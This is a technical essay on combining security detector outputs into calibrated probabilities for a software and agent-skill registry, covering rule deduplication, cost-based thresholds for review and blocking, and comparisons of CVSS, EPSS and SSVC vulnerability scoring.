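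The system compares each new alert with its existing groups of alerts, using only the features that both sides report, such as source address, target, class of attack and time. Each feature gets a similarity from 0 to 1 and an expectation, also from 0 to 1, of how closely it should match if the alerts are related. The overall similarity is

(E1 × S1 + E2 × S2 + …) / (E1 + E2 + …),

where S is a feature's similarity and E its expectation. The new alert joins the most similar group if the result is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a group of its own. A feature can also have a minimum similarity, and falling below it rules out a match however well the other features agree.

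The expectations allow for differences that don't matter. Suppose two alerts have the same target and nearly the same time, related classes of attack and different source addresses:

| Feature | Similarity | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 |
| Class of attack | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Source address | 0 | 0.1 |

The overall similarity is 1.98 / 2.4, or 0.83. The expectation for the source is low because attackers usually forge the source address in this kind of attack. If that expectation were 1, the overall similarity would be 0.60.

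Valdes and Skinner use the method in stages, first joining repeated alerts from one sensor, then reports of the same incident from different sensors, and finally the successive steps of an attack. An attempt to break in is more likely to follow a probe than to precede one, so their table of similarities between classes isn't symmetrical.

In three weeks of live monitoring, the system reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups. In a 15-minute simulated attack, joining the repeated alerts from each sensor reduced more than 1,000 alerts to about 60. These figures measure only the volume of alerts. Valdes and Skinner don't report how often the system joined unrelated alerts, and they set the similarities between classes by judgment. The method also doesn't estimate whether an event is a real attack, but it gives each group the highest priority of any alert in it, so repetition doesn't raise the priority.

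### A procedure for merging

The registry should first list the hypotheses to be assessed, such as "this package steals credentials" or "this skill has more access than it needs", and assign each check to the ones it is evidence for. Each hypothesis then gets its own total. A warning about broad permissions counts towards "malicious" only if measurements show that it should. Someone has to read the rules and some of their findings to assign the checks, because category names don't give enough information. Gao and colleagues found that 59% of 168 threat categories don't specify what the attacker is trying to achieve.

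The next step is to remove copies, many of which can be found by comparing the text of the rules. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 repositories, including repositories copied in full. Using fingerprints that stay similar when the text changes slightly, they reduced these to 94,400 distinct rules, an average of 89 copies each. On a deliberately difficult test, with disguised copies and lookalikes that do different things, this method had an F1 score of 0.77, so it missed some copies and merged some rules that were different.

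Copied rules are especially troublesome once someone edits one of them. When an author fixes a noisy rule, the copies in other repositories don't change, so a merged collection can contain both the fixed version and the old one. Recording each rule's original source makes it possible to take the author's latest version.

Running the checks reveals duplicates that are worded differently. If 200 unrelated checks each fire on 100 of 100,000 packages, any two will share 0.1 packages on average. Even among all 19,900 possible pairs, one that shares five packages would be very surprising, so any such pair is worth examining.

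Two checks that fire on the same packages may be copies, or both may be accurate. The registry can tell the difference by looking at what they matched. If both matched the same line of code, they are probably one piece of evidence, even if they have different names. If one matched a hidden download and the other a stolen publisher account, the package has two separate problems. Shared alarms on packages that reviewers have found harmless are the clearest sign of dependence.

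Checks that overlap without being copies belong in a group. The simplest treatment is to cap the group, so that it never counts for more than its strongest member. If there is enough data, the registry can instead measure how often each combination within the group occurs among bad and harmless packages. Here are the results when A, B and C all fire, if B fires on 20% of A's false alarms and C is independent of both:

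| Treatment of A and B | Combined ratio with C | Chance of being bad |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply as if independent | 30 × 10 × 4 = 1,200 | 55% |
| Measure the pair jointly | 75 × 4 = 300 | 23% |
| Cap at the stronger of the two | 30 × 4 = 120 | 11% |

Measuring the pair jointly gives the correct answer. The cap is too low because it leaves out what B adds, but it is much closer than the result of multiplying. For larger groups, joint measurement soon becomes impractical because each added check doubles the number of combinations, but logistic regression can account for much of the overlap.

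The registry should then run the whole merged set on harmless items, preferably its own, because the Windows system files and popular applications used in the YARA test wouldn't show how a rule behaves on agent skills. For each check, the most useful figure is the number of harmless items that only it flags, because removing the check would clear exactly those items. A check with many of these false alarms and few unique catches can stay as supporting evidence, without being able to flag an item by itself.

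YARA Forge's *Streamlined Public YARA Rule Collection* follows part of this procedure. It gathers rules from many public repositories, converts their descriptions to a standard form, and removes duplicates by comparing the rules' logic as well as their names. It gives each rule separate values for quality, importance and score, and lowers the quality value if the rule has technical problems or is known to fire on harmless files. Users choose from three packages based on how many false alarms they can accept. In December 2023, the strictest package kept 7,164 rules and left out 2,441, about a quarter of the total.

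That is a sensible way to select rules, but it doesn't estimate how likely a file is to be malicious when several of them fire. Sigma's common format also makes rules easier to merge, but its levels mix confidence with importance, so two "high" rules from different authors may not be equally strong evidence.

The last step is to recalibrate, because thresholds and probability curves from before the merger no longer apply. Otherwise the merged set can perform worse, as in the firewall tests, where switching on more hand-weighted rules lowered detection at a fixed false positive rate. Recalibration is also needed when a supplier changes a detector. In data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, while in Koc and colleagues' snapshot from the end of May it flagged 8%. The registry had grown severalfold in between,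 and the two studies may have counted flags differently, so the cause is unclear. But if nearly all of those skills were harmless, the highest possible likelihood ratio for a flag, which is 1 divided by the false positive rate, would have risen from about 3 to about 12 in under three months.

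## How should a pipeline act on the merged judgment?

Once the registry has a probability, the best action depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless package and C_FN the cost of missing a bad one. If a package is bad with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

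*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Charles Elkan. Suppose missing a bad package does 200 units of harm, and reviewing a harmless one wastes staff time equivalent to 1 unit. A review is then worthwhile when the probability that the package is bad exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. Blocking a harmless package does 20 units of harm, because people who depend on it lose access, so blocking is worthwhile above 20/220, or about 9%.

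Each threshold compares one action with letting the package through. A registry that can both review and block also has to compare reviewing with blocking. Suppose packages stay online until someone reviews them, and a bad one does a tenth of its damage in that time. The loss from choosing review is then 1 unit, plus 20 if the package is bad.

| Detectors that fire | Chance of being bad | Expected cost: let through | Expected cost: review | Expected cost: block | Cheapest |
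|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55% | 109 | 11.9 | 9.1 | Block |
| A and B | 17% | 33 | 4.3 | 16.7 | Review |
| Only A | 1.0% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 19.8 | Review |
| Only B | 0.27% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 19.9 | Let through |

Blocking is better than review only when the risk is above about 48%, so a package with alarms from A and B should go to a reviewer even though its risk is well over 9%. The 9% threshold is for systems that have to decide without a reviewer, such as a web firewall.

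The rule needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, not just scores that rank packages. If the registry mistook noisy-OR scores for probabilities and blocked everything above 9%, it would block every package with an alarm. Per 100,000 packages, that would stop 88 bad ones and about 16,200 harmless ones, at a total cost of about 326,000 units, compared with 20,000 for having no detectors. Blocking above 9% with the correct probabilities costs 16,000, and the mixture of review and blocking in the table costs about 10,300.

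A single fixed threshold doesn't require a full calibration curve. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that only scores at the threshold have to be calibrated, because the ranking of scores is enough to decide every other case. The operator of a firewall that adds up points could find the total at which 9% of requests are attacks and block anything higher. But the operator would have to find a new total whenever the relative harm of missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests changed. With a calibrated probability, they would only need to set a new threshold.

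The costs are also hand-set numbers, but they often don't have to be exact. In the running example, every blocking threshold between 5.9% and 17% gives the same decisions, so the cost of a missed package can be anywhere from 100 to about 315 units without changing them.

A threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody chose that ratio. Blocking only above 90% makes sense if a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss. Canale found a similar implicit threshold in the rewards used to train a small language model that either closed alerts or sent them to analysts. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing it earned 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earned 0.5p, so closing earned more whenever p was below 40%. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of the alerts about attack types it hadn't seen, compared with 36% before.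 Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but couldn't test that directly, and a fivefold penalty for closing real attacks gave mixed results.

### Severity changes the costs

C_FN, the cost of missing a bad package, should reflect how much harm the package could do. If it could expose a payment system and a miss would cost 10,000 units, blocking is worthwhile when the probability that the package is bad exceeds 0.2%. If the worst it could do is show unwanted advertisements, at a cost of 20 units, the threshold rises to 50%.

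The probability should stay the same in both cases, so that people can check it by counting outcomes. If an author raises a probability from 1% to 10% because the consequences would be terrible, much as MYCIN's experts did for *Pseudomonas*, the next calibration will bring it back down to 1%. Until then, a pipeline that also lowers its threshold for severe cases counts severity twice.

Wrongly blocking a package and missing malware in it both do more harm when the package has a million users than when it is obscure. If both harms are ten times greater, the blocking threshold is still 9%, though a reviewer should look at the popular package sooner.

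### When there aren't enough reviewers

With the costs in the table, the registry should review 2,534 of every 100,000 packages. If its staff have time for only 500, they should start with the packages where a review prevents the most expected loss, which is the probability times the damage that the review would prevent. If some reviews take longer than others, the registry can rank packages by the expected loss prevented per hour of review.

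When all bad packages are equally harmful, this means starting with the packages most likely to be bad. The 500 reviews would cover all 310 packages on which A and one other detector fired, plus 190 of the 498 on which B and C fired. They would find about 33 bad packages, while reviewing all 2,534 would find 56. The next package in the queue has a 1.6% chance of being bad, so reviewing it would cost 1 unit and prevent about 2.9 units of damage. The registry can use that figure to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

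Differences in severity can change which case comes first. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units is an expected loss of 100, so it comes before a 17% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 34. This comparison only works if twice the severity number means twice the harm, which isn't true of most severity levels.

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds the limit into the decision threshold instead. A threshold allows immediate decisions, but the workload can exceed the budget when the data drift. Taking the top cases from each day's ranking keeps the workload constant but delays decisions.

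The share of attacks found also depends on whether the budget counts only false alarms or every case file analysts open. Canale's tuned graph fusion finds 71% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, but only 46% if analysts open just the ten highest-scoring case files a day, because real attacks take up some of those ten places. A budget also has to grow with the system. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one pipeline found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

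### Direct routes to reviewers

Some pipelines send certain signals straight to a reviewer, whatever the merged score. Canale recommends this for rare, severe signals and for any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. A language model then decides whether to close the remaining alerts.

These routes limit the harm from the model's mistakes. When the model judged every merged alert, it removed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks without any alert. In three test runs of the complete pipeline, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Most of that protection probably came from the rule for high-risk alerts, since the route for severe signals raised the share of attacks found by at most 1.9 percentage points.

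Sending alarms straight to analysts can also use up the false-alarm budget. A similar pipeline without a language model did this with all severe alarms about running programs. It found 67% of attacks with 30 false alarms a day, compared with 63% and 11 a day when noisy-OR combined those alarms with everything else. Within a budget of ten false alarms a day, the version with the direct route found 56% of attacks, while the fully merged version still found 63%.

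A direct route makes sense for a signal that seldom fires, would be very harmful to miss, and gets too little weight in the merged score. If a miss causes a loss of 10,000 units, even an alarm that is right once in 1,000 times is worth a review, but a weighted mean could easily score it too low to trigger one. A direct route also makes sense for evidence the merged score doesn't include. Risk Based Prioritization's *What Users Ask For* quotes the advice that evidence of real attacks on a software flaw should override a forecast of whether attacks will happen.

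A check with a measured likelihood ratio in the registry may not need an exception. A ratio of 10,000 alone raises the probability from 0.1% to 91%. Rule authors will often believe their own rule deserves a direct route, so false alarms from these routes should count against the same budget as all other false alarms.

### One number or several?

With a single number, packages with the same evidence get the same treatment, the threshold is clear, and anyone with outcomes can test the predictions. But the number hides which kind of risk the pipeline found. A 2% chance of credential theft that would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a 20% chance of a cryptocurrency miner that would cause a loss of 100 both have an expected loss of 20. They belong at the same place in the queue, but the user should respond to the theft by changing passwords and to the miner by removing a program.

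Teams that patch software flaws face the same choice, and they have three well-known schemes:

| Scheme | Result | Version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity from 0 to 10 | 4.0 is the newest, but 3.1 is more widely used |
| EPSS | Probability that someone will observe exploitation within 30 days | 5, announced for 15 June 2026 |
| SSVC | A recommended action | Dated releases, with separately versioned decision tables |

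CVSS 3.1 rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, merges the three ratings with the noisy-OR formula, and adds a figure for how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. A flaw that is easy to exploit isn't necessarily likely to be exploited. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says the basic score describes the worst case, and strongly recommends adding information about current threats and the user's own systems. NVD, the US vulnerability database, doesn't supply that information, so many people see only the worst-case score.

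EPSS scores come from a model trained on observed attacks. Empirical Security, which produces the scores, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on a ranking measure, up from 0.514 for version 4. Guessing scores about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The company also refined the scores' calibration. It points out that patching everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean patching over half of all published flaws.

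*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared these three schemes and a fourth, the Exploitability Index, on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. Agreement between schemes was no better than chance or barely better, and the highest kappa was 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists. Because of ties, 198 flaws qualified for the CVSS top 20. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the schemes because each measures something different.

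That advice seems right, but the low agreement doesn't show that any of the schemes is bad at its job, because a severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attackers. The study's criticism of EPSS is also too harsh. Of 1,226 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% beforehand. But a 50% threshold makes sense only if a needless patch costs as much as an attack. If an attack costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. The test also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it can't check calibration, and its data end before versions 4 and 5. More seriously, 22.4% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before their exploitation was known.

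Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, also found strong disagreement when they applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a proprietary score to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network attacked in 2015. They drew nearly the opposite conclusion and proposed composite scores. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether patching by a composite would prevent more harm than using the scores separately.

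SSVC avoids a sum. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to set patching priorities from four facts: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each combination:

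| Exploited flaw? | Publicly exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and a forensic check |

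No points system could reproduce these deadlines. On a machine that isn't exposed, the deadline is 14 days for known exploitation alone and 60 days for an automatable attack with total control. Known exploitation would therefore need more points than automatability and total control combined. On an exposed machine, the same deadlines are 14 days and 3 days, so known exploitation would need fewer points than the other two combined.

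A table like this is easy to follow and to challenge, but its deadlines are still human judgments. It also doubles in size with each added fact, so a registry with 100 checks can't use one for its raw findings. Missing facts are a problem even for a table that uses only four. VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* reports that only 45.8% of listed flaws have SSVC data, which leaves agencies to assess many flaws themselves.

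A pipeline can combine these approaches. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes using an EPSS probability as one input to an SSVC decision. A registry that keeps a separate total for each kind of harm could similarly use a small table or the expected losses to choose an action.

### What a verdict should report

CVSS sets a useful precedent. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* requires anyone who publishes a score to include the ratings behind it, so that others can see where it came from. For a package that sets off A and B, the registry's record might be:

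| Part of the verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The package contains malware |
| Probability | 17% |
| Contributing checks | A fired (+14.8 decibans), B fired (+10.0), C ran and found nothing (−1.8) |
| Missing or failed scanners | None |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 1,000 |
| Last calibration | 1 November 2026, version 12 of the weights |
| Action | Review |

A failed scanner can change the action. If only B fires, the package has a 0.27% chance of being bad and the registry lets it through. But if A crashed instead of finding nothing, the chance is 0.66%, which is enough for a review. Readers who know the base rate used can update the result when that rate changes. If 1 package in 500 is now bad, the 17% becomes 29%.

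The version and date matter because a model update can change a score even when nothing else has changed. On 15 June 2026, the date announced for EPSS version 5, one flaw's score rose from 0.08% to 0.63% and another's fell from 4.84% to 1.06%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5849* and *CVE-2026-9513*, respectively. A team that patches everything above 0.5% would have switched to patching the first flaw, probably only because of the new model.

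Attackers who learn how a pipeline scores packages will change their packages to score lower. The pipeline's probabilities therefore stay valid only if the registry keeps checking them against recent packages, including some that the pipeline let through.
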